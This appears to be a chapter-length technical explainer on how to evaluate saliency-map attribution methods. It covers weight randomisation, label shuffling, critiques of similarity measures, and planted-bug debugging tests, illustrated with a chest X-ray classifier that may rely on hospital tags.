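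Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of network. The largest was Inception v3 on ImageNet, whose filter weights, biases and normalisation variables they randomised in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. The other two were small networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They were a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters over the image, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Before randomisation, the CNN was 99.2% accurate on MNIST and the MLP 98.7%. The random weights came from a bell curve with its tails cut off, and draws from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

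They compared maps by rank correlation, with and without signs, on every network. For ImageNet they also used SSIM and a measure that compares the directions of edges in the two maps. They left both out for the digit and clothing images because these measures are poorly suited to the images' artificial structure.

### What happened to the maps

Adebayo and colleagues reported that the plain gradient and GradCAM changed when they randomised the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results.

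The case closest to the engineer's is a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues computed a Guided Backpropagation map of one X-ray with the trained network, then randomised every weight and computed it again. The two maps were almost indistinguishable. Suppose the engineer's Guided Backpropagation map traces the letters of the hospital tag. A network that had never been trained on X-rays might well have produced the same letters, so she can't tell from the map whether her classifier relies on them.

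In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie and Zhang (2018) argue from theory and experiments that Guided Backpropagation essentially recovers part of the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision. That would explain why the maps are crisp and insensitive to the weights.

The results for the two GradCAM methods are less clear. GradCAM scored near the top on SSIM, alongside Guided Backpropagation, even though Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that respond to randomisation. The high score is probably an artefact of the measure. They computed SSIM over windows five pixels wide, and each cell of GradCAM's coarse grid is much larger. Both maps are therefore nearly flat inside most windows, and SSIM treats two flat patches as having the same pattern.

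Guided GradCAM is the product of the GradCAM map and the Guided Backpropagation map, so if the GradCAM highlight moves from the bird to the sky, the highlight in the product should move too. But a conference reviewer noticed that the Guided GradCAM maps in the submitted draft looked identical to the Guided Backpropagation maps, pixel for pixel, and still showed some attribution in a corner where GradCAM was zero. An evaluator planning to use Guided GradCAM should rerun the test on it rather than rely on the 2018 result.

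After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, a person could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, and SSIM stayed high. But the attributions had lost their original signs, and the signed rank correlation had already collapsed. Whether these methods appear to respond to the weights therefore depends on the measure used.

### A model with two features

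A linear model small enough to work by hand shows where the split comes from. The input is $x=(1,0)$ and the trained weights are $w=(3,-1)$, so the score is $w\cdot x=3$. We then replace the weights with random ones, first $(0.5,\,2)$ and then $(-0.5,\,2)$. Normalising a map means dividing it by its largest absolute value, as display software commonly does.

| | Trained (3, −1) | Random (0.5, 2) | Random (−0.5, 2) |
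|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (0.5, 2) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| The same, normalised | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| The same, normalised, without signs | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The gradient shows that the trained model is most sensitive to feature 1, while both random models are most sensitive to feature 2. Gradient times input loses this difference because feature 2 is zero, so its product is zero whatever its weight. After normalisation, the trained model's map is the same as the first random model's. The second random model's map differs only in sign, and a display that drops signs removes that difference too.

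Whether this counts as a failure depends on the question. If we want to know what each feature added to the score compared with an all-zero input, feature 2 added nothing in any of the three models, so it is correct for the maps to match on that feature. But suppose feature 2 is the hospital tag, and the engineer wants to know what a different tag would do. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowers the trained model's score from 3 to 2 and raises the first random model's from 0.5 to 2.5. The two models' normalised maps are identical, so a reader could not get both answers from them.

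Normalising also hides the size of the attributions. In this example, the unnormalised entries of gradient times input add up to the score, which is 3 for the trained model and 0.5 for the first random one. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their normalisation can hide such properties, but argue that people looking at the pictures couldn't normally see them anyway.

### The linear model in general

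Adebayo and colleagues give the same analysis for a linear model of any size, $f(x)=w\cdot x$. The gradient is $w$ for every input, so SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, also returns $w$. If the tester randomises the weights, both methods return white noise unrelated to the original map, so both pass the test.

For integrated gradients, the extra factor of one half in the paper's formula, $(x-\bar{x})\odot w/2$, comes from a slip in applying the definition. The method evaluates the gradient of $f$ at each point $\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})$ on the line from the baseline to the input. For a linear model that gradient is $w$ at every point, so

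$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1 w\,d\alpha=(x-\bar{x})\odot w .$$

The printed version integrates $w\alpha$ instead of $w$, and $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$. The extra $\alpha$ probably comes from the notation. Adebayo and colleagues write the integrand as $\partial S(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))/\partial x$, and differentiating that whole expression with respect to $x$ introduces a factor of $\alpha$ through the chain rule. The definition uses the model's gradient evaluated at $\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})$, without that factor.

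With random weights, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline, $x-\bar{x}$, by a random number, so it returns a noisy copy of the image. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) attributes the method's problems on real photographs to the same cause, which is that $x-\bar{x}$ does not depend on the model's parameters.

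To check how strong this effect is on ImageNet, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each image by two unrelated random vectors and compared the products. The image dominated the products even when the vectors differed drastically. A network's gradients tend to look like noise, so gradient times input may mostly reproduce the image.

### Whether to keep the signs

The argument about signs began with an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It made the broader claim that networks with random weights and networks with learned weights produce similar explanations. Adebayo and colleagues measured rank correlation, averaged over 200 images per dataset, and found that even plain gradient explanations stayed remarkably consistent through much of the cascade.

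Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to the workshop analysis in *A Note About*, defending integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They repeated the cascade on 50 handwritten digits and attributed the high correlations to the analysis having dropped the signs of the scores and counted pixels that integrated gradients must score as zero.

The problem with the zeros is simple to work out. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of them exactly zero, whatever the network. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the remaining pixels have positive values that are completely unrelated between the two. The zeros tie for the bottom ranks in both maps and the other pixels fill the top ranks, so the maps agree about which group each pixel is in. For a large image, the rank correlation comes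 to about

$$\rho\approx\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}.$$

At $p=0.5$ this is 0.86, and at $p=0.8$ it is 0.98. Two maps that agree only on where the digit is black would therefore look almost identical by this measure. Sundararajan and Taly found correlations close to 1 in the real cascade.

When they ignored signs and kept only the pixels that weren't black, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at about 0.4. It didn't reach zero because both maps were still multiplied by the same digit. Multiplying the digits by pairs of unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.42, so the maps from the random networks were about as different from the originals as the shared multiplier allows. When they kept the signs and all the pixels, the correlation fell to 0.

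Zero similarity is the wrong baseline for a method that multiplies by the input. The engineer could get a better one by randomising her classifier twice, independently, and measuring how similar the two sets of maps are. If the trained classifier's maps are no closer to a random network's maps than two random networks' maps are to each other, the remaining similarity comes from the film and the architecture.

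A signed correlation of zero doesn't show that a method highlights different pixels when the network changes. If the method always highlighted the same pixels and only their signs changed at random from one network to another, the signed correlation would also be around zero. The map would depend on the weights only through its signs, and the same pixels would still rank as most important. An evaluator needs both the signed and the absolute-value correlation to tell this case from one in which the highlighted pixels change.

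The measure should also match how the user reads the map. The clinical researcher who asks which features of the film raise the pneumonia score and which lower it needs to see the signs of the attributions, so a display without them is useless to her even if the method computes them correctly. The engineer who asks whether changing the tag would change the decision in either direction may well be looking at a display that shows only the size of each attribution. If so, the comparison without signs describes what she sees, and integrated gradients does badly on that comparison.

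Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions in separate channels. Parts of a digit "8" then visibly flip from positive to negative as the network becomes random. They concede that nobody yet knows how viewers interpret the difference, and they say their reply doesn't show that these methods are trustworthy. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports rank correlation both with and without absolute values, and its claims are narrower as a result. The plain gradient, which had seemed suspect in the workshop paper, passes the later paper's tests.

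### Shuffling the labels

The other test concerns the connection between images and labels in the training data:

1. Shuffle the training labels among the images, so that an image's label no longer has anything to do with its content.
2. Train a network of the same design on the shuffled data until its training accuracy is above 95%.
3. Compute maps for this network and for the normally trained one on the same test images, and compare them.

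A network can reach 95% training accuracy on shuffled labels only by memorising them, which large networks can do. On new images, it does no better than random guessing. The high training accuracy matters because testing a network that had barely started to learn would almost repeat the test with random weights.

This test is relevant to tasks that depend on the labels, such as finding films with the wrong diagnosis attached or explaining how the signs in a film relate to pneumonia. A method that responds only to the difference between trained and untrained weights would pass the first test, which overwrites the weights, but fail this one, because both networks being compared have been trained. A method that reads only the weights and the image can't respond to the labels unless it responds to the weights.

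The test is harder to run, since the engineer would need the training films and enough computing power to train another classifier. She should also train a second classifier on the correct labels from a different random start. Different starts lead to different weights, and she needs to know how much the maps vary for that reason before she attributes any change to the labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the two small networks. The results from both tests compare as follows.

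| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Changes, though SSIM stays high | Changes, with more scattered highlights |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes visibly, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Looks similar, but the signs change | Signs change, but the shape of the digit remains |

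SmoothGrad applied to the gradient also changed substantially when the labels were randomised. Guided Backpropagation did somewhat better here than with random weights, though the improvement would be hard to see by eye. For the network that had memorised random labels, its map still gave positive relevance to most of the strokes of a zero, as one would expect for a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could just as easily accept the integrated gradients map of such a network as legitimate. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the black background removes everything except the digit from the map.

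One of the conference's reviewers wasn't fully convinced by the test, because the features that help a network memorise an image may also help it classify the image. A network that has learned to label one particular zero as a seven still has to recognise that zero by its strokes. Some overlap between the maps could therefore be correct, so a partial resemblance here is weaker evidence against a method than an unchanged map.

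### What a failure rules out

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that fail these tests are inadequate for tasks that are sensitive to the model or the data, but not that the output of these methods is worthless. A map that ignores the weights may still depend on the network's architecture, which can be useful with little or no training. In their workshop paper, they cite an experiment in which a simple classifier, trained on the features computed by an untrained three-layer CNN, misclassified only 2% of handwritten digits. Other researchers have trained a network from random weights on only one image and used it to remove noise or fill in missing parts.

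So a network designer might use a map from Guided Backpropagation to learn something about which structures in an image a convolutional network preserves. Adebayo and colleagues would allow that use, but only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. The engineer's task isn't one of them, because the same architecture trained on films without tags would not have learned to use the tag.

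They offered the tests as a first filter for new methods and described the paper as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods." A reviewer said more bluntly that the tests can identify bad explanations but cannot really identify good ones.

Researchers sometimes conclude more from these tests than the tests can show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps, and applies the cascading test to them. The maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, which the paper takes to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees." The result removes one reason to distrust the maps, but it can't show that they highlight the right regions.

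The weight test is now standard in the field, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues re-examine it in detail in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). A failure can be less clear-cut than the 2018 results suggest. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test on a different set of images.

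## Reading a pass or a fail in a randomisation test

Guided Backpropagation failed the 2018 weight test on every network and dataset, but Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images may explain some of the failures. An MNIST picture contains one digit on a black background, and an ImageNet photograph often has one centred object, which the label names. A network with random weights may respond to that digit or object too, because there is little else in the picture. Correct maps of the random and trained networks would then highlight the same thing, so they would match even though the method had worked properly.

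### When the images cause the fail

Yona and Greenfeld draw a causal graph with four nodes: the task (a set of images with labels), the image, the model (trained or random) and the map. An arrow runs from the task to the model, because the network trains on that task, and another from the task to the image, because testers pick images from the same dataset. The image and the model each have an arrow to the map. The graph therefore links model and map in two ways, directly and by a back-door path that runs from the model back to the task and then forward through the image. To remove this confounding, they average over tasks:

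$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(E(x;M_t)-E(x;M')\big)\Pr(t\mid x).$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and $\Pr(t\mid x)$ is the probability of the task given the image. The 2018 test is the special case that includes only natural tasks.

It is debatable whether this is confounding, because Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same image, and in the graph as drawn, holding the image fixed already closes the back-door path. But the criticism still holds without the graph. How much training changes a map depends on what the network learned to do, so a small change on one task doesn't imply a small change on another.

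To show this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks for which a correct map has to change:

- **Half-deleted digits.** They delete the bottom half of an MNIST digit with probability one half, and the network learns to say whether anything is missing. Given an ordinary, complete digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map looks clearly different from a random network's.
- **Digit versus added shape.** They add a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learns to name the digit and another learns to name the addition, both with 99% test accuracy. The maps highlight the digit for one network and the shape for the other.
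- **Paired photographs.** Each image combines two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. The label always comes from the espresso's group of five classes. For a network fine-tuned to about 77% accuracy on this task, the map highlights only the espresso. For a random network, or one trained only on ordinary ImageNet, it highlights both pictures.

The plain gradient also passed on the shape and photograph tasks. The evidence is fairly thin because the researchers compared example maps by eye. Still, the task with added shapes is close to the engineer's problem. Its two networks receive the same pictures but rely on different parts of them, much like a classifier that relies on the lungs and one that relies on the hospital tag.

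Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the 2018 argument, that nobody should debug a model with a map that doesn't depend on the model. Their results also give no reason to use Guided Backpropagation to find damaged weights in the bone X-ray network. But the invariance argument doesn't apply to the question of which pixels matter, because the right answer may have been similar before and after randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld worry that a careful version of the test may be too weak to separate existing methods, since both methods they tried passed.

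The result of a randomisation test also depends on the type of data. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* compares integrated gradients with a version that leaves out the multiplication by $x-\bar{x}$. On an Inception network, leaving out the multiplier almost halved the SSIM after randomisation, and the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade onwards. On a language model that classified film reviews, both versions changed almost completely. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up the attributions over that list lets positive and negative values cancel, so little of the input's structure remains. The paper recommends computing maps with and without the multiplier to see how much of the map comes from the input.

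Some failures do reflect real insensitivity. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) analyses methods that replace the gradient's backward pass with rules of their own. At each layer, such a rule multiplies the signal from above by a matrix, and for some methods the product of these matrices approaches rank one, which means it can be written as $c\gamma^\top$ for two vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. If $r$ is the signal that arrives from the top layers, the map is approximately

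$$c\gamma^\top r=(\gamma^\top r)\,c .$$

The bracket is a single number, so randomising the top layers, which changes $r$, rescales the map or flips its sign but leaves the pattern $c$ unchanged. The paper shows that one method, deep Taylor decomposition, necessarily behaves this way. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with a reference value, was the only modified method tested that did not converge to rank one. A failure backed by a derivation like this is much stronger evidence than a high similarity score alone.

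### Why noise passes

Suppose the engineer's software ignored the classifier and filled each map with random numbers. The maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated, so the software would get an excellent score.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, prove a version of this for SSIM. The first fraction in the SSIM formula can't exceed 1 in absolute value, because $2|\mu_a\mu_b|\le\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2$. With the means and variances fixed and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ restricted to zero or above, the second fraction, $(2\sigma_{ab}+k_2)/(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+k_2)$, is smallest when the covariance is zero. The absolute value of SSIM is then at most

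$$\frac{k_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+k_2}.$$

For example, if $k_2=0.0009$ and each map has a variance of 0.05, the bound is $0.0009/0.1009\approx0.009$, so a map that contains no information gets an almost perfect score. For a method whose maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.5, the same variances give a covariance of 0.025. The second fraction is then $0.0509/0.1009\approx0.50$, so ranking the two by SSIM would favour the noise.

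Changing the similarity measure doesn't help much. Binder and colleagues prove the same result for rank correlation and for mean squared difference. If we scale every map so that its average squared value is 1, two unrelated maps with means near zero have a mean squared difference of about 2. In their experiments, the plain gradient and integrated gradients had mean squared differences close to 2.

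That result doesn't show that these maps are noise, because a method that responded perfectly to the weights could also score near 2. There is some reason to suspect noise, since gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble it. The engineer can check by adding invisible noise to a film and recomputing its map with the trained classifier. If the new map differs from the original as much as the randomised classifier's map does, she can't attribute the change under randomisation to the weights.

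### What survives when the top layers are random

For most of the cascade, the lower layers keep their trained weights. The network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ is the randomised ones. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of $\phi$, it doesn't affect the network's output either, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful map gives that pixel a score of about zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

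Binder and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16 by randomising everything above layer 12. They computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divides the output score among the units below, layer by layer, down to the pixels. Across five random draws, the maps still highlighted features such as the outline of a fish and a golf ball, and still showed grass and the surface of a lake as irrelevant.

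Strongly active regions also tend to remain important. Take a unit in the first randomised layer, and divide some of its inputs into a strong group and a weak group, with every strong activation at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. Draw the weights from a bell curve centred on zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total overtakes it is at most

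$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right),$$

where $n_{\text{strong}}$ and $n_{\text{weak}}$ are the numbers of inputs in the two groups. With $K=10$ and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. With nine times as many weak inputs, it is about 9%. The theorem covers a single unit, though the maps from whole networks looked consistent with it. If the hospital tag's sharp black letters strongly activate the lower layers, they will probably still affect the output after the top layers become random, and a faithful map should still show them.

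Skip connections preserve even more. They copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output, so part of the signal never passes through the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the originals, and the LRP map barely changed. The part of the map that came through the randomised weights changed a lot, but it contributed little to the whole map.

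These arguments explain why maps stay similar in the middle of the cascade better than they explain similarity at the end. Once every layer is random, no trained features remain, although sharp edges may still produce large activations. In the 2018 tests, Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed similar even then, so trained lower layers can't be the whole explanation.

### Opposite rankings from two tests

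Binder and colleagues began their study because two kinds of test ranked explanation methods differently. They ran both on three ImageNet classifiers, averaging over 1,000 images. In the randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. LRP also did poorly. In an occlusion test, which blurs the patches with the highest scores in a map and records how far the class score falls, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat all three gradient methods.

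Both results could be right. A map can highlight pixels that matter to the classifier and still look much the same for other classifiers, especially when most of them would respond to the same edges. Guided Backpropagation tends to trace edges, which blurring removes. An edge detector might therefore also do well on this occlusion test, but the comparison didn't include one.

Several of the researchers had also helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the ranking. That doesn't affect the proofs, but it is a reason to want another group to replicate the occlusion result. The researchers acknowledge that occlusion has a weakness, since it tests the classifier on partly implausible images. They would keep the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the explanation, but stop using the similarity score to rank methods that pass.

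### Attempts to repair the test

Binder and colleagues suggest measuring change only where the network can respond to the input, or leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They admit that these refinements are hard to define formally or need tailoring to each architecture. A simpler suggestion is to divide each map by the square root of its average squared value, because the usual division by the largest value makes the comparison depend on one extreme pixel.

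Hedström and colleagues introduced two new versions of the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The smooth version applies SmoothGrad's averaging to every method's maps before comparing them. They measured similarity by SSIM, and the results stabilised at about 50 noisy copies of each image. Running the smooth test on the plain gradient amounts to running the original test on SmoothGrad.

With this averaging, the gradient methods' similarity scores rose strongly, while Guided Backpropagation's hardly changed. This supports the idea that noise had been helping the gradient methods. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise explains a small part of the gap. Hedström and colleagues also point out that averaging may remove something the user would see. If the engineer's software displays the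 noisy map, testing the averaged map doesn't test the one she sees.

The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's attribution values into $B$ bins, 100 in their experiments, and computes the entropy of the histogram:

$$H(E)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i,\qquad q_{\text{efficient}}=\frac{H(E_{\text{random}})-H(E_{\text{trained}})}{H(E_{\text{trained}})},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The idea is that a fully random network has less definite outputs, so a faithful explanation of it should be less orderly. Suppose there are four bins, and the trained network's map has 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of the others. Its entropy is 0.94. If the random network's map spreads its pixels evenly, the entropy is 1.39, and the score is $0.45/0.94\approx0.47$. A positive score counts in the method's favour.

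This version needs only two maps for each image, and it mostly avoids giving noise a better score, because a random map has about the same histogram both times. However, a histogram contains no information about position. Suppose randomisation moves the brightest 200 pixels from the tag to the left lung without changing any values. The two histograms are identical and the score is zero, although the map has changed in the way that matters to the engineer. I would therefore not use the efficient version alone for a question about where a classifier's evidence is.

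Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods and a random map on four combinations of network and dataset. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on the efficient test, reversing the 2018 order. No method was consistently best, and in some settings LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below the random map.

Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable each version of the test was. A reliable test should give stable results after a minor disturbance to the images or weights and different results after a severe one. In 16 comparisons, the efficient version came first nine times, the smooth version seven times and the original never. But all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. For one group of methods, the smooth version scored below the original on all four combinations.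 The repairs are modest improvements, and Hedström and colleagues warn against relying on any one measure.

Changing the order of randomisation made a bigger difference to some methods. When randomisation started from the bottom layer, every method's maps changed more, including those of Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in the usual order. The researchers conclude that all the methods they tested pass if the result is treated as a simple pass or fail. This gives the engineer little reassurance, because two classifiers that differ only in whether they use the tag may have very similar filters in their lowest layers. A method could respond strongly to changes in those filters and still miss the difference she cares about.

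The original version of the test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports absolute rank correlation and absolute Pearson correlation, which compares the attribution values themselves. Similarity was higher by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. A noise map would also have produced a low rank correlation.

### A method built to pass

Researchers can design a method specifically to pass the test. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a gradient-times-input map for every class. They keep a pixel's positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. They set all other pixels to zero.

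This competition makes sense because a pixel that supports "goat" more than "gazelle" is poor evidence for "gazelle", even if it raises both scores. When Gupta and Arora randomised any layer of VGG-19, the new maps became almost blank, while the bird stayed visible in the ordinary maps. They also trained a network on digits with shuffled labels, and the competition removed the digit's shape from its map.

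But the blank maps follow largely from arithmetic. Gupta and Arora estimate that with $k$ classes and random gradients, a pixel becomes zero with probability $1-1/k$. That estimate counts only wins by the highest score. Their rule also keeps the lowest negative scores, so if the class scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that a pixel survives is

$$\frac{2}{k}\left(1-2^{-k}\right).$$

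With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about 0.2% of pixels survive, or roughly 100 in a 224 by 224 image. With two classes, three-quarters survive. If the engineer's classifier has one output for pneumonia and one for its absence, the X-ray would probably remain recognisable after randomisation. Whether the method passes therefore depends heavily on the number of classes, which has nothing to do with whether the method finds the right pixels in a trained network.

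An engineer could still learn from a blank map that something had badly damaged the top layer, but she couldn't use it to tell whether the map of a healthy classifier is correct. For trained networks, Gupta and Arora judge the maps by eye and find them comparable in quality to those from gradient times input, and they report no occlusion test. They suggest that researchers look for checks that disrupt the network less.

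### A procedure for the engineer

Suppose the engineer tries two methods, P and Q, and measures the average similarity between maps of the same films. The numbers here are invented.

| Classifiers compared | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and fully randomised | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Trained from two different random starts | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Randomised in two different ways | 0.04 | 0.44 |

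Q is the better candidate for further testing, even though P scores far better in the top row. P's maps differ as much between two trained classifiers as they do after randomisation, so its low score may reflect noise. Q's maps are fairly consistent between trained classifiers and become much less similar after randomisation. The remaining similarity of 0.45 is about the same as that between Q's maps for two unrelated random networks.

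A reasonable procedure is:

1. Use films that contain at least two things a classifier could rely on, and train one classifier to predict pneumonia and another to identify the hospital from its tag. Edit the tags and lungs to confirm what each classifier uses, then check that the maps differ in the right places.
2. Randomise all the weights and compare the maps with the originals, reporting similarity both with signs and with absolute values. If you also run the cascade, state the order of the layers.
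3. Put a pure-noise map through the same comparison. A method that scores about as well as noise needs the check with invisible noise added to the film.
4. Train the pneumonia classifier again from a different random start and compare the two sets of maps. Confirm by editing films that both classifiers rely on the same evidence, since otherwise their maps ought to differ.
5. Reject the method for this task if its maps don't distinguish the classifiers in step 1, or if randomising the weights changes its maps no more than a new random start does. Keep the remaining methods for further tests, and don't rank them by their similarity scores.

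## Planting known bugs in the data, the model and the input

Engineers worry about faults such as a hospital tag in the training X-rays or a few hundred images labeled with the wrong diagnosis. These are subtler than fully random weights, which an engineer would notice from the network's accuracy alone. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers and checked whether 15 attribution methods revealed them. Because they had made each fault, they knew what was wrong before they looked at any attribution maps.

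### Where a bug can enter

The study counts as a bug any contamination of training or prediction that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that lead to errors. Training finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise a loss $L$ on the training images and labels, and prediction applies those weights to a new image:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}L(X_{\text{train}},Y_{\text{train}};\theta),\qquad y_{\text{test}}=f_{\theta^*}(x_{\text{test}}).$$

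Each category of bug corresponds to one part of these formulas.

| Category | Part affected | Bug planted | Radiograph example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contamination | $X_{\text{train}}$ | Spurious background | Hospital tag predicts the diagnosis |
| Data contamination | $Y_{\text{train}}$ | Flipped labels | Clerk enters wrong diagnoses |
| Model contamination | $\theta$ | Re-initialised weights | Software fault overwrites a layer |
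| Test-time contamination | $x_{\text{test}}$ | Images from another dataset | Classifier for adults receives a child's film |

Adebayo and colleagues describe two more bugs without testing them. One is a layer that accidentally stays frozen during training (model contamination). The other is software that processes new images differently from the training images (test-time contamination).

A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer called the categories neither sound nor complete. Some networks first learn from unlabelled data, and a bad set of that data has no obvious place in the formulas. It is also unclear whether to blame the data or the model when a tiny, deliberate change to an image fools a classifier. Still, the categories help a tester decide what to hold fixed and what to change.

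Each bug needs its own test because the explanation has to reveal something different for each one, and a method that does well on one test may do badly on another. A map can expose a spurious background by highlighting it. To expose a wrong label, the map has to differ from the one that the correct label would have produced. Guided Backpropagation, for example, scored about as well as the plain gradient on the spurious background, but its maps hardly changed when the researchers re-initialised the upper layers of a network.

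### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

To plant the spurious background, the researchers cut the animals out of about 10,000 photographs, half of birds and half of dogs, and pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A small convolutional network trained on these pictures was 97% accurate on skies and bamboo forests without animals, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared each method's maps with two answer keys, using SSIM averaged over 190 images. The first key is a mask that is white over the background and black over the animal. The second multiplies that mask by the method's own map of the background alone. Scores on the second key ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, which they took as evidence that the methods identify the spurious signal. They reported similar evidence from the first key, but two methods scored very poorly on it.

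| Method | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

SmoothGrad-Squared squares each value in a SmoothGrad map, and VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image. Of the 15 methods, these two ranked last on the first key and in the top two on the second.

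The likely reason is that squaring makes a map dark. A pixel at 0.2 of the maximum drops to 0.04, and VarGrad also works with squared quantities. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows how heavily SSIM can penalise a difference in brightness: a plain black image compared with a plain white one scores 0.0001. Take a patch of background where the key is white and the map is a uniform 0.03. With the usual constants, SSIM is

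$$\frac{2(1)(0.03)+0.0001}{1^2+0.03^2+0.0001}\approx0.06.$$

A uniform map of 0.35 would score 0.62. The first key therefore gives higher scores to maps that are bright all over the background, even though a classifier might recognise bamboo from a few stalks. The second key compares a dark map with another dark map made by the same method, so the penalty for darkness largely disappears.

Maps that contain no information about the classifier also score high on both keys. Suppose the animal fills 20% of the picture. A completely white map matches the first key everywhere except on the animal and scores about 0.80, higher than all 15 methods. An edge detector scores roughly 0.8 on the second key, because it draws the same bamboo with or without the dog and so matches the key almost exactly outside the dog. A map of all zeros scores a perfect 1, because its key is all zeros too.

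Adebayo and colleagues calibrated the scores only against random noise, which scored 0.000003 on average. Their table has no scores for a network trained on ordinary backgrounds, so we can't tell how much of a score of 0.83 comes from the bug and how much from the picture.

### Did the network ignore the animals?

Both keys may be wrong about which parts of the image the network uses. Accuracy of 97% on empty backgrounds shows that the background is enough for the network to predict the class, but the network might use the animals as well. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone and on animals alone. A map that highlights the dog could therefore be correct, even though the answer key counts it as an error.

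They also point out that cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole. The outline reveals the class, so even a map that highlights only the background may reflect the network's use of the dog's shape.

They fix this by weakening every signal except the planted one. For a two-class problem, they keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the planted signal according to the new labels. A classifier that ignores the planted signal has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$, the original image contains no information about the new label.

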